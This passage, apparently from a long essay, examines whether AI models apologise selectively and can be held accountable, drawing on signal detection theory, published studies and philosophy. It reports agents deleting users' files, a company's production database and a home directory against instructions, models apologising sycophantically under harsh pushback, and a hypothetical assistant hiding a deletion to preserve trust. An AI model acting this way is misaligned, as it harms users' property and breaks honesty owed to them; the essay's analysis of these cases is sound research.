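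Both strategies are therefore among the best available, and the definition of meta-reflection allows the assistant to use either. Changing the assistant's memory or time limit doesn't help, because the two strategies still tie whenever both are feasible. If the experimenter also deducts a little for each word, the compliment scores higher.

Now suppose she adds 10 points for owning up when, and only when, the assistant owes it to someone. Apologising for the deletion scores 30, and the compliment still scores 20. An assistant with meta-reflection toward this larger goal will apologise, so sufficiency holds. But to earn the extra points reliably, it must distinguish the deleted file from the harmless slip and the false accusation, so it must already be competent with the norm. The sufficiency claim is then true but doesn't explain what the assistant has to know, just as saying that anyone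 who makes the best move in every position can play chess doesn't explain what a chess player has to know.

Fleig-Goldstein can accept this second result without contradiction. He never claimed that meta-reflection explains how a system does well at a goal, and he leaves it to engineers to discover which processes could produce it. He can also say that a system may be committed to a task but not to admitting its mistakes, since these are different norms. But then meta-reflection about disk space gives no reason to expect apologies, and a developer who wants them has to aim at the norm of apology separately.

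#### Could an apology serve the task?

One possible reply is that the two strategies don't tie. A user who complains and gets a compliment may stop trusting the assistant, check all its work, or take away its access to her files, so an assistant that apologised might free more space over a longer period. This reply is plausible, and better than treating apologies as decoration. It means that an experimenter who scores only one session may have defined the goal too narrowly.

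But an assistant that apologises to preserve trust is tracking her trust, which is not the same thing as what it owes her. Suppose she hasn't noticed the deletion. Let *t* be the trust that the assistant loses by telling her, *T* the trust it loses if she finds out for herself, and *p* the probability that she does. If trust is all that matters, the assistant should tell her only when

t < pT.

Her claim to an apology doesn't depend on how often she opens the folder. But if the assistant considered only trust, and telling her would lose 2 units of it while her finding out would lose 20, it would stay silent whenever the chance of discovery was below 10%. Smith has a related worry about offenders who mainly regret being caught. The same calculation could also favour apologising for the invoice, if she is angry enough and unlikely to check the log.

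A defender can reply that these strategies fail in the long run. Users share their experiences, logs become public, and an apology that follows every complaint soon means very little. An assistant with many users might therefore earn the most trust by apologising exactly when it should. This may often be true, and developers could use it in training. But it depends on users finding out often enough, and we most need the assistant to admit fault when they don't find out.

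#### Could other commitments supply the apology?

The other answer develops Fleig-Goldstein's remark about a web of commitments. People don't usually learn to apologise as a separate skill. Someone who cares about honesty, keeps her word and respects other people's decisions about their own property will often see that she should apologise, even if nobody has taught her a rule for that situation. If an assistant had these commitments, the experimenter might not need to add points for owning up.

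An assistant that was careful not to mislead the user would describe the deletion accurately instead of praising her observation. But honesty isn't enough for an apology, since Helmreich's Jack answers every question truthfully and still hasn't apologised. To apologise, the assistant also needs to treat the user as someone who had a claim on it because of her authority over her own files.

This is the best answer to the dilemma, because it explains how a system could apologise in situations its developers never anticipated. It also changes the source of the system's competence, which is now a set of commitments with the right content, including some about other people. Meta-reflection helps the system keep these commitments under pressure. That fits Fleig-Goldstein's own doubt about whether more meta-reflection *alone* would be enough.

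He could still argue that an assistant without those further commitments is committed to the user's instruction, because owning up belongs to a different norm. This seems right for a rule of arithmetic, where a correction is usually enough, but it is less convincing for an instruction that protects a person's belongings. If Helmreich is right, an assistant that overrides such an instruction and then carries on as before is still treating its user as someone it may override. It would then fail to respect her decision about the folder, even if it now checked every path and left all her receipts alone.

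## Whether language models apologise selectively

An assistant that apologises after every complaint never misses an apology it owes, but it also apologises for deleting an invoice that the user herself moved. She therefore can't tell from an apology whether the assistant did anything wrong. An experimenter testing whether a model recognises when it owes an apology has to count its apologies both in cases that call for one and in cases that don't.

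### Recognition and readiness

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well someone recognises something from how readily they report it. To apply the theory to apologies, we assume that each complaint gives the model some evidence that it owes an apology, and that the model apologises when the evidence passes a threshold. The evidence is usually stronger when the model does owe an apology, but some complaints that don't warrant one give stronger evidence than some that do.

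Let H be the share of owed cases in which the model apologises (hits), and F the share of unowed cases in which it apologises anyway (false alarms). Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The value d′ measures how well the model tells the two kinds of case apart, with 0 meaning not at all. The value c measures its threshold for apologising, which is negative if the model apologises readily and positive if it is reluctant.

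The following counts are invented. Each model faces 100 cases in which it owes an apology and 100 in which it doesn't.

| Model | Apologies when owed | Apologies when not owed | d′ | c | Share of its apologies that it owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 70 | 0.32 | −0.68 | 53% |
| Original, tuned to apologise more | 95 | 91 | 0.30 | −1.49 | 51% |
| Selective | 70 | 20 | 1.37 | 0.16 | 78% |

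Tuning added 15 owed apologies but also 21 needless ones, and left the model about as able as before to tell when an apology was owed. An evaluator who counted only owed apologies would miss this and rank the tuned model first and the selective model last. The selective model's 30 missed apologies are a real fault, but its developers could fix part of it by lowering the threshold for apologising. With the same d′, it could match the original model's 80 hits with about 30 false alarms, compared with the original's 70.

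Even if a model has a good d′, users may not be able to rely on its apologies, because complaints that deserve one may be rare. If only one complaint in ten deserved an apology, the selective model would make about 7 owed and 18 needless apologies per 100 complaints. With only 100 cases of each kind, chance could also move the original model's d′ by almost 0.4 either way, so that model might not be distinguishing the cases at all.

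*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compared how successive OpenAI and Anthropic models refuse requests, and found that apologies had become less common at both companies. This may be an improvement, since declining a harmful request rarely wrongs the person who made it. But the same decline would appear if the models had become more reluctant to apologise for anything.

### Apologising to a user who objects

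The largest of the experiments on apologies tested how models respond when a user disputes an answer. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) wrote 210 questions on health, law, finance, politics, religion, science and history, split evenly among requests for facts, explanations and advice. Fourteen models answered every question, and the researchers then challenged each answer.

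They used six kinds of challenge, which disputed:

- the truth of the claim
- the grounds for it
- the model's competence
- its agreement with established knowledge
- its right to give advice
- the harm its advice might do

Not every kind of challenge suited every question. Each challenge came in a mild, a medium and a strong version. For example, the mild version of one criticism was "I don't think that's quite right", and the strong version was "That's completely false". This produced 2,310 scenarios and 32,340 replies. The models ranged from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 to five small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

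Llama 3.3 70B, itself one of the 14 models, labelled each reply for whether the replying model had kept, softened, dropped or replaced its claim, whose authority it appealed to, how it treated the user, what support it offered, and whether it explicitly apologised. On a sample of 320 replies, Llama's labels for apologies matched a human expert's 97% of the time. Agreement about what had happened to the claim was much lower, both between Llama and the expert and between two human experts, mostly because softening a claim is hard to tell from keeping it.

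The models apologised in 32.7% of their replies, and they kept the original claim in 58.7% of those. When a user doubted that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, one model answered, "You are right! The Berlin Wall fell in 1989. My apologies for the error." The models kept the claim in 68.1% of replies without an apology, so they were only slightly more likely to change it when they apologised. These percentages imply that models apologised in about 39% of the replies in which they changed their claim and 30% of those in which they kept it. If we treat the changed claims as the cases to detect, d′ is about 0.25, a little worse than the original model's d′ in the invented example.

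The models varied widely around the average. When Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral 7B and Grok 4.1 apologised, they kept their claim more than 85% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B dropped theirs more than half the time. Dropping a claim is not necessarily better, since the claim may have been right.

Apologies also became more common as the wording grew harsher, from 22.5% after mild challenges to 33.1% after medium and 42.4% after strong ones. This is the most telling result for selectivity, because the harsher challenges followed the same answer and made the same criticism. In signal detection terms, harsh wording seems to lower the model's threshold for apologising. A person who writes "That's completely false" may be more upset, which would justify a sympathetic "sorry" but not an apology for an error the model hadn't made.

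Alnasser and colleagues can't say how many of the apologies were warranted. They challenged the models regardless of the first answer, and describe their study as an account of behaviour, not a judgement of it. For the factual questions, two further models checked the first answers and rated about 96% of them correct. Apologising for a mistake in a correct answer would be a false alarm. But the 32.7% also covers explanations and advice, which have no comparable answer key. The label also includes replies such as "I apologize if there was a misunderstanding", which contain no admission of fault.

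The researchers have published their data, so someone could compare how models replied when challenged on right and wrong factual answers. About 40 of the 980 first answers were wrong, and each drew nine challenges, which might be enough for a rough estimate across all the models. But the comparison would only show whether models apologise for errors. A wrong date usually needs only a correction, so a model could do well on this measure and still fail to distinguish a slip from wronging someone.

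### Apologising after a defection

Games give an experimenter more control over who has done what to whom. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) used the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In its standard version, each player receives a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, that player receives no penalty and the other receives 10. Two other versions changed the penalties but kept the temptation to defect.

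The researchers told each model how the last round had ended instead of letting it play that round. The model decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words and picked a reason from a list, such as remorse or repairing trust. It then saw the other player's decision and message, and chose whether to cooperate in the next round. The other player was always a copy of the same model. In some games, the researchers also supplied an earlier round and said who had apologised after it. In a separate experiment, a model that apologised could take on some of the other player's penalty as compensation. There were 8,640 games in all.

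The design includes players who owe an apology, because they defected against a cooperator, and players who don't, because they cooperated and were exploited. The table gives the difference between the two groups' apology rates in games with a history, and then what the models did after defecting against a cooperator.

| Model | Gap in apology rates (percentage points) | Cooperated after apologising | Paid compensation when possible | Cooperated after paying |
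|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.2 | 96% | 29 of 30 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.1 | 99% | 8 of 30 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.8 | 73% | 14 of 30 | 36% |
| Mistral Large 3 | −10.8 | 48% | 30 of 30 | 60% |

Gaps as large as those of GPT-5.5 and Gemini imply a d′ of about 4 or more, far above any in the invented example. Mistral apologised more often after the other player's defections than after its own. Without a history, it apologised in every game, whichever player had defected, so its d′ was 0. Claude did better without a history, apologising after 17 of its own 30 defections and 6 of the other player's 30, which gives a d′ of about 1.

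Whether Claude apologised also depended on whether the other player had apologised in the previous round. When Claude had just exploited the other player, it apologised about 70% of the time if both had apologised in that earlier round, but only 23% of the time if Claude alone had. People also tire of being the only one to apologise. Still, the other player's earlier failure to apologise doesn't obviously excuse Claude from apologising for the new defection.

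A model may score low because it confuses the two options, even if it understands when people should apologise. In several messages, Claude invited the other player to "cooperate" by choosing the option that meant defection. A model that makes this mistake will sometimes apologise for the wrong round. The high scores are also limited evidence, because the models were told each player's choice and penalty before being asked whether to apologise. GPT-5.5 and Gemini could use these facts when given them, but the games don't test whether they would notice them during another task. The players also hadn't promised to cooperate, so it is debatable how far a defection wrongs the other player.

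A model's later choices show whether it acts on its apology. GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always cooperated after apologising for an unprovoked defection. Claude cooperated in 73% of such games, compared with 41% when it had not apologised, so its apology was some evidence that it would cooperate. Mistral's apologies were much less useful as evidence. After both players had defected, it cooperated in 49% of games when it apologised and 94% when it didn't. In all 30 games without a history in which Mistral apologised for having been exploited, its copy apologised too, and then both defected.

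The models could not have paid compensation after being exploited, because the rules capped a payment at the other player's penalty, and a player who has just exploited someone has a penalty of 0. The lack of payments in those rounds therefore doesn't show that compensation is more selective than verbal apology, even though Mistral apologised every time. The rules did allow payment after mutual cooperation, so it is more informative that no model paid then.

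Paying compensation was not a reliable sign of better conduct either. Mutual cooperation followed every compensated apology from GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but for Claude it followed 3 of 14 apologies with compensation and 9 of 16 without. The samples are small and the models chose when to pay, so these results don't show that compensation made cooperation less likely. They are still evidence against treating a costly apology as proof of commitment, as people often do.

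### Good apologies without selectivity

Developers might try to improve apologies by asking users which ones they like. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made one of three mistakes. It suggested nursing or teaching to a woman who liked problem-solving, cited an article that didn't exist, or gave a booking time in the wrong time zone. Participants then chose between two of three kinds of apology, each followed by the same correction. A rote apology was just "I'm sorry". An explanatory one also described how the mistake had happened, and an empathic one also described how it might have affected the user.

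In 1,326 comparisons, people preferred explanatory apologies to empathic ones, and both to rote ones. About half of those who chose an explanation said they valued having one. But for the biased career advice, people liked the empathic apology best. The explanatory version blamed stereotypes in the training data, and some participants took this as an excuse. For the invented article, the differences were too small to be statistically reliable.

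Every option included an apology, so the study measured which apology participants preferred, not whether they wanted one. A model trained on these choices could learn to explain itself well without learning when not to apologise. Participants also disagreed about when an apology was needed. In their comments on the biased advice, 40% treated it as a minor error and 19% as a major one, and some saw nothing to apologise for. Calculating d′ requires labelling each case as warranting an apology or not, and people would dispute the labels for cases like this one.

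Another approach is to train models on examples of people putting things right. Hong, Choi and Kim (2025), in *NormGenesis*, used GPT-4.1 to write 10,800 dialogues in English, Chinese and Korean. In a third of them everyone keeps to a norm, in a third someone breaks it, and in the rest someone breaks it and then repairs the damage. Nearly all the repairs include an apology, from 93% in Korean to 99% in English, but the usual order of steps differs by language. The most common English sequence is explanation, apology, compensation. Chinese dialogues tend to put the apology first, and Korean ones tend to begin with empathy.

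Hong and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on a sample of these dialogues and compared it with a version trained on NormDial, an older collection without this type of repair. Both versions continued 100 conversations in which someone had broken a norm, and human judges preferred the new version's continuation in 82. The two collections differ in other ways as well, so the repairs may not account for the whole improvement. More importantly, every test conversation contained a breach, so a model that made its characters apologise every time, even when they had done nothing wrong, could have done well. The training data already includes dialogues in which nobody has anything to repair, and these could be used in a better test.

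### Agents that deleted files

Outside the laboratory, several agents have done something similar to what the assistant did in the Receipts case, but replied much better. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who told a Claude Code agent in 2026 to work on copies of his files and leave the originals alone. The agent tried to clear out an old test environment, followed 614 folders that were really pointers to his working files, and deleted 48,218 of the originals in under two minutes. It then told him, "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something."

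The headline calls this an apology. In the quoted words, the model admits the act and some responsibility for it, but doesn't mention the instruction or express regret. The admission was still more useful than a graceful apology an hour later would have been, because the developer could stop work at once. The story comes from a Reddit post that is no longer online, so the details are uncertain.

In April 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Blaze Media's *Rogue AI's sudden disobedience wipes companies' data* quotes the agent's reply when the founder asked why. The agent cited its rule against destructive commands that nobody had requested, said it should have asked first, and concluded, "I violated every principle I was given". *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*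 (Mallett, 2026), which seems to report the same incident, calls the reply an apology.

The PocketOS agent identified the rule, the act and its own fault, and it offered no excuse. Most of its answer is about its own procedure. It said that it guessed, didn't verify and didn't read the documentation. The quoted part doesn't mention the rental firms that lost their bookings. This is roughly what one would expect from an agent that monitors itself well but pays little attention to the people it harmed. However, the founder had asked why it acted, so an answer about procedure is fair. The agent that deleted a law professor's notes came closer to addressing the person it had harmed. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* quotes it as saying, "You're right to be angry."

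These agents' later behaviour matters more than their wording, but the published accounts focus on the loss and the reply. None of them shows that an agent handled its next deletion differently, and a new session would start with the same tendencies unless someone had added a safeguard.

News stories like these also cannot show how selectively agents apologise. Reporters choose cases with large losses and quotable replies, and have little reason to cover a needless apology for a file that was never missing. At most, the stories show that current agents can admit a serious breach, sometimes before anyone complains. In *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC*, Landymore describes another unprompted admission, by an agent that had deleted fifteen years of family photographs, which the owner later recovered. Agents therefore don't always reply "Great observation", but these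 cases cannot show how common that reply is.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A model might apologise unselectively because it does not check its own conduct well enough, in which case better self-monitoring would raise d′. Or it might find its errors but misjudge which of them wrong someone, in which case it would need to better understand the norm and the person affected. An experimenter could test these hypotheses by varying both self-monitoring and this understanding in the same experiment.

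1. She writes pairs of transcripts that are alike except for one fact, so that the assistant owes an apology in one and not in the other. The user's complaint has the same wording in both.
2. She gives each transcript to the model under four conditions: with neither kind of help, with a self-review, with information about the norm, and with both.
3. In the self-review, the model compares the log of its actions with the task, the instructions and its own stated aims. It lists every discrepancy and then revises its draft reply.
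4. The information consists of a short note. It states the general norm in the same words for both members of a pair, and says who relied on the assistant's work and for what. It doesn't say whether the assistant broke the norm or ought to apologise.
5. Where a condition lacks the review or the note, the model gets a task or text of the same length about something irrelevant, so that extra reading and writing can't explain the result.
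6. Human judges who don't know the condition decide whether each reply accepts blame for something the assistant did to the user. The word "sorry" alone doesn't count.

The complaints must also be equally harsh across the conditions, because harshness strongly affected the models that Alnasser and colleagues tested. The review should be limited to reading and writing, since extra checking that can run commands can cause the kind of wrong it is looking for. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes an agent that began a safety review of its own clean-up script. The review included a test, and the test's own clean-up deleted the developer's home directory.

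To distinguish the hypotheses, the experiment needs pairs of transcripts that contain the same error with different consequences. For example, the assistant might report 41 photos instead of 42 in both transcripts, but the user says in only one of them that she is copying the number into an insurance claim. Self-review would find the same discrepancy in both, and only its effect on her would differ. Suppose instead that the assistant deleted the invoice in one transcript and the user moved it in the other. This pair would not distinguish the hypotheses, because a careful look at the log shows what happened, and both hypotheses therefore predict that self-review will help.

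For pairs of this second kind, the hypotheses predict different patterns of d′. The numbers are again invented.

| Hypothesis | Neither | Self-review only | Information only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better self-monitoring is enough | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| The model lacks a grasp of the norm and the person | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Each kind of help needs the other | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.8 |

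If the middle row is right, self-review may still make the model apologise more, because it finds more errors and apologises for all of them. Its apologies might rise from 80 owed and 70 unowed to 88 and 80. An evaluator who counted only the owed apologies would report an improvement, although d′ would still be about 0.3. The note could have a similar effect if any mention of an affected person prompts an apology. That would lower c without raising d′, and would count against the second hypothesis.

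The experimenter should calculate d′ separately for each kind of pair. If half of the cases where no apology was owed were false accusations, self-review would raise the combined d′ even if it did nothing for the insurance claim. With 100 cases of each kind, she could distinguish a d′ of 0.3 from one of 1.4, but she would need about 700 of each to distinguish 0.3 from 0.5.

A clear rise in d′ from self-review alone would support the first hypothesis, though critics could say that the model had already learned the norm from text and the review only prompted it to apply it. If only the note helped, a defender of self-monitoring could say that the review should have covered the effect on the user. The experimenter can test this by adding the question "Whom did this affect, and what had they asked for?" to the review, without supplying the answers. If d′ then rises to the level it reached with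 the note, the model had the relevant knowledge but its review lacked the right questions. If it doesn't, the model needs information that it can't work out from the transcript.

Existing work supplies parts of this design. The games used by Ufeoshi and colleagues resemble the information-only condition, since the prompt states each player's choice and penalty, but no version omits those facts or adds a self-review. Their high scores should not be compared with the weak pattern in the disputes over answers, because both the models and the tasks were different. Ufeoshi and colleagues also cite an "Act-Assess-Apologise" framework by Harland and colleagues (2023), in which an agent identifies its undesirable behaviour, apologises, and adapts to the user's preferences. This framework is similar to this design, but it combines self-assessment and sensitivity to the user in one system, and the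 question is what each contributes without the other.

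## Being answerable to other people

Suppose a developer runs such an experiment and ends up with an assistant that apologises exactly when it owes an apology. Some philosophers would deny that even this assistant is accountable to the user, because they think accountability is a relation between parties, which no ability in one party is enough to create. Similarly, however honest and well organised I am, I don't owe you money as a debt until you have lent me some.

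Most relational theories of responsibility also require the responsible party to have certain abilities, just as a loan requires a borrower who can understand what she is agreeing to. The theories differ on which abilities are required and on what the relation adds.

### Making and answering demands

Stephen Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) contrasts two ways of getting someone to take his foot off yours. You can tell him that it hurts, which gives him the same reason to move that he would have for relieving anyone's pain. Or you can demand that he move, which gives him a reason only if you have the authority to demand it and he has to answer to you. Darwall calls such reasons second-personal. Someone with second-personal competence can recognise this authority in another person, make the same demand of himself, and hold himself to it.

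An assistant that restored the receipt because missing files are bad would miss the second-personal reason, which is that the user had told it to leave the folder alone and was entitled to do so. Following the jurist Samuel Pufendorf, Darwall adds that threats alone cannot create an obligation. A man who lifts his foot off yours only because he fears a punch does not accept that you may demand it. Darwall also argues that anyone who makes a demand must presuppose that the other party can accept their right to make it. But this presupposition can be false, as when someone orders a frozen laptop to wake up, so users' demands are not evidence that assistants have this ability.

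In *Conversation and Responsibility* (2012), Michael McKenna compares holding someone responsible to a conversation. It starts when a person does something that seems to show what she thinks of the people it affects. Someone then blames her, and she can reply with an excuse, a justification or an apology. A language model that answers blame with "Great observation" is replying as if the user had offered advice. However, people also blame colleagues silently, and they blame the dead. McKenna can treat open blame as the basic case and explain silent blame by reference to it. But if the exchange need not take place, a responsible agent needs only the ability to take part in one, and that ability is again a fact about the agent herself.

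David Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) distinguishes three ways of being responsible. An act is attributable to someone if it expresses what she cares about, so that others can admire or despise her for it. She is answerable for it if it reflects her judgement of the reasons, so that others can ask why she did it. She is accountable, in Shoemaker's narrow sense, if it shows how much regard she has for others, so that they can be angry or grateful. He thinks that some psychopaths are answerable but not accountable. The same might be true of an assistant that could say why it deleted a file but had no regard for anyone. Models sometimes invent their explanations, so someone would need to check the assistant's explanation before concluding that it was even answerable.

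Victoria McGeer argues that holding people responsible helps them develop the abilities that responsibility requires. A father who tells his four-year-old that she should have asked before taking her brother's scooter treats her as slightly more capable than she is, and this is partly how she learns to ask. *Find the Gap* (Vallor and Vierkant, 2024) links this to Manuel Vargas's view that the practice is justified if it makes people more responsible. It can seem unfair to blame a child for something she cannot yet do, so McGeer's claim is easiest to defend when blame helps the person blamed. Complaints help an assistant beyond the current conversation only if a developer uses them in training.

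### Whether a model can mean an apology

*Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) uses examples like this one to argue that chatbots cannot genuinely apologise. A user opened a chat with Microsoft Copilot by saying that a wrong answer from the other day had cost $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry and wanted to help make things right, but it had to ask what the topic had been because it could not identify the answer it was apologising for.

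On one account, an apology is a way to repair a relationship, and it works only if each side recognises the other as a moral agent and the offender can change on purpose. Chatbots cannot meet these conditions, on this account, because they have neither beliefs nor intentions. A chatbot writes "I" because people do, but repeating people's words does not give it their attitudes.

Magnus and colleagues acknowledge that it is disputed whether models have anything like beliefs, but another of their arguments does not depend on this. They argue that people can usefully pretend that a chatbot makes assertions because doing so leads them to facts about the world, much as pretending that some stars form Orion's belt helps them find their way around the sky. Pretending that a chatbot has apologised is not useful in this way, because it leads only to more pretences about the chatbot.

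This depends on how the chatbot apologises. Magnus and colleagues concede that users would learn something from a system that apologised more for graver mistakes and refused to apologise when it had made none. GPT-5.5 came fairly close to this in the Prisoner's Dilemma games, where it apologised mostly for its own defections and nearly always cooperated afterwards. A player who took those apologies at face value would have predicted its behaviour in the next round well, so the apologies were informative, though Magnus and colleagues could still deny that they were real.

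Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, offers a more general argument that language models cannot be morally responsible. In outline:

1. Only an agent that can bear commitments is morally responsible.
2. To bear a commitment, an agent must have thoughts that mean something to it, and must be able to take its actions as its own.
3. Language models can do neither.
4. So they are not morally responsible.

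Keshet supports the third premise by describing how models work. A model calculates probabilities for the next piece of text and then samples from them, so it may give different answers to the same prompt. He points out that this variation is not a choice, and that the text means no more to the model than "22°C" means to a thermometer.

Some of this evidence is out of date. Keshet writes that sampling plays no part in training, which is true of the long first stage on human text. But in the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models, the model samples its own answers, and training strengthens the tendencies that produced the high-scoring ones. A more serious objection is that a description of a model's probabilities will leave out commitments whether or not the model has any, just as a description of a person's firing neurons leaves out theirs. Keshet replies to functionalists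 that matching a person's inputs and outputs would not make a system's states meaningful to it, but he does not say what observation would show that they were meaningful.

His argument is stronger against anyone who infers commitment from fluent moral talk, because a model may defend keeping promises in one conversation and breaking them in another. But experimenters can measure such inconsistency, and some future model may not have it. They can also begin to test whether a model treats its actions as its own, as Lindsey did when he forced a reply on a model and asked whether it had meant it.

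### Having something to lose

An apology may seem hollow if nothing can happen to whoever makes it. *Norm Participation Grounds Language* argues that organisations must take responsibility for the commitments their systems appear to make, because a system cannot "suffer the consequences". Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, quotes a more detailed version of this argument from Butlin and Viebahn. A developer could keep a record of a chatbot's errors and make the chatbot more careful as the record got worse, but Butlin and Viebahn say that a bad record would not be bad *for* the chatbot, because it has no interests.

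Courts fine companies even though companies have no feelings, so feelings may seem unnecessary for accountability. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* mentions List's suggestion that AI systems might bear responsibility as organisations do. But when a company is fined, its shareholders lose money and its managers may lose their jobs. A model isn't made up of people, so unless it has interests of its own, it is no worse off when a user takes away its access to her files.

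It is less clear that accountability requires such a loss. Taking away the assistant's access protects the user whether or not the assistant minds. If Darwall is right, someone who complies only to avoid a loss has not accepted the demand, so a capacity to suffer would not give the user the acknowledgement they want. That capacity matters more on a theory like Rosen's, in which a blameworthy person deserves to suffer.

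Assigning the commitments to the company raises a different problem. If I tell you that the bank is open on Sunday and it isn't, I owe you in particular an apology or an excuse. Löhr argues that nobody is answerable in this way to the user of a sophisticated chatbot. He imagines a home assistant that fails to turn on the oven at six. The maker's technicians find no defect, because the assistant is still learning and its mistakes are part of how it learns. Löhr concludes that we must either extend our notion of responsibility to chatbots or accept that they do not really speak.

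His argument is weak for assistants whose weights stay fixed after release, because their mistakes come from a model that the developer has finished training. Even in the oven case, a company can owe a customer an answer if it sells her a product that it knows will make mistakes that harm her.

*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) argues that if machines cannot be responsible, this also affects when their outputs can give us reason to believe something. If a colleague tells me that the rest of a folder is intact, I can rely on her partly because she will have to answer to me if it isn't. An AI assistant's assurance needs other support, such as a good record of accuracy or a person who will answer for it.

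Vallor and Vierkant think the distinctive problem with AI systems is their lack of vulnerability. They argue that it cannot be limited knowledge and control, because people also act on influences they do not notice and invent reasons afterwards. People who hold one another responsible are vulnerable to each other, and software lacks the moral and emotional experiences this requires. The work of building and running a system is also spread over so many people that few of them are answerable to those it harms.

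Vallor and Vierkant's own premises suggest an objection. Following McGeer and Vargas, they justify practices of responsibility by whether these produce more responsible agents. By that standard, the practice would succeed if complaints made a system more careful, even if the system was vulnerable to nobody. Vallor and Vierkant hold that the practice works because the parties are vulnerable to each other, which is plausible for people but is an empirical claim about any other kind of system. The objection does not affect their point about engineers and managers, who can feel shame and lose their reputations, though a company can decide whether they ever hear from the people its product has harmed.

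### Standing as a position

*Asymmetric Communication* argues that making a commitment means occupying a position in a practice where others can challenge what one says, impose sanctions, and stop treating one as entitled to say it. It therefore rejects the search for a capacity that models are missing. A model's output has a place in the practice only because people take it up, judge it and answer for using it. Experiments on introspection show how a model's reports depend on its internal states, but this dependence does not put the model in a position to owe anyone anything, and no benchmark could detect such a position, however capable the model.

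This is a convincing argument against inferring accountability from self-monitoring. Even a perfect record of one's actions does not oblige one to explain them to anybody. The argument doesn't show that a model could never be answerable to other people, and the paper leaves open whether future institutions could make that possible.

We would then need to know when an institution should grant standing. A parliament could make toasters answerable for burnt toast, but the law would be silly because toasters lack the relevant capacities. Institutions can also wrongly withhold standing, as the law Huck grew up with did when it gave Jim no right to complain about the people who owned him. A defender of the positional view can reply that Jim exchanged reasons with Huck and others, so he had a place in their practice whatever the law said. This is a good reply, but it appeals to what Jim could do.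 Capacities therefore matter as grounds for giving someone standing, even if having them is not the same as having standing.

### What behaviour can settle

The functional view starts from those capacities. Fleig-Goldstein argues that if an experimenter changes a system's circumstances and sees it still keep to a norm, that is enough evidence that the system is committed to the norm. Defenders of this view can point out that we judge one another similarly. We ask a new colleague why she missed a deadline without first checking whether her thoughts are meaningful to her. If some further property made no difference to how anyone answered complaints or kept promises, it would be hard to see why those practices should depend on it.

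The argument strongly supports the claim that a model can take part in the practice of answering to others, but only weakly supports the claim that it can deserve punishment. Whether it is fair to make something suffer depends partly on whether it can suffer, and good behaviour in tests does not settle that. We have more evidence that the human colleague can suffer, because she has a body and a history like ours and, unlike a model, was not trained on millions of other people's apologies.

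List and Pettit's conditions for holding an agent responsible could guide functional tests. Dai (2024) explains in *Beyond Personhood* that the agent must face a choice that matters morally, be able to judge the options, and have the control needed to choose between them. Dai doubts that AI systems have this control for many kinds of harm, since an agent may judge an action to be better but be unable to take it. In the Receipts case, however, the assistant could have left the file out of its delete command.

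Under a positional criterion, accountability depends on a model's relations to other people, so testing the model alone can't establish it. Similarly, examining my brain wouldn't show whether I owe you money, but a loan agreement could. Suppose two companies deploy identical copies of a model. One company ignores complaints. At the other, an officer must reply within a week, and if she upholds a complaint, the assistant loses permission to delete files until it has explained its actions. Both copies would get the same score on every benchmark, but an auditor could find the difference by filing complaints at both companies and recording who replied, what changed and who bore the consequences.

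Such an audit might show only that the officer is accountable. To find out whether the assistant's own answers mattered, the auditor would have to vary them. If the officer restored the permission after a good explanation and refused after a bad one, the assistant would at least have a role in the process. An experimenter could then check whether the assistant still gave good explanations when someone misled it or it had too little memory. The positional and functional tests therefore complement each other, although neither would satisfy someone who thinks accountability requires suffering.

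### Apologising without a memory

*AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) identifies three capabilities that a machine needs to apologise for a known fault. The machine must attribute the fault to its own behaviour and understand how this conflicted with the user's needs; explain the cause; and adapt its later behaviour. To apologise before anyone complains, it must also detect the fault. The table applies these capabilities to a model whose weights do not change between conversations.

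| Capability | Same conversation | New conversation, nothing stored | New conversation, with a stored note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the fault | if the log is still in its context | no | only if the note records it |
| Attribute it | yes, from the log | only on the user's word | from the note |
| Explain it | partly, and it may invent reasons | no | as far as the note goes |
| Adapt | until the conversation ends | no | if it follows the note |

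Copilot was in the position described in the middle column when it apologised for the $130. A model that has only the user's word cannot tell whether a complaint is true. It could express sympathy and say that it has no record of the answer.

Someone who forgets can still apologize, but they are limited in what they can promise. A person with severe amnesia who promises to be more careful needs a notebook or a friend to remind her, and an AI assistant could use a stored note in the same way.

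But the note would not bind the assistant's later versions. The company may replace the model with one that ignores such notes, and the model that made the promise cannot prevent this. A finance minister can, by contrast, commit her country to repaying a loan in thirty years, when someone else will hold her office, because the country remains the borrower and has authorised her to sign. When one version of an assistant replaces another, the company remains. If it had authorised the assistant to promise that no later version would touch the folder, the user could hold the company to that promise. Adaptation beyond a single conversation, which Harland and colleagues list among the machine's capabilities, therefore depends largely on other people.

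### Answering to a forum

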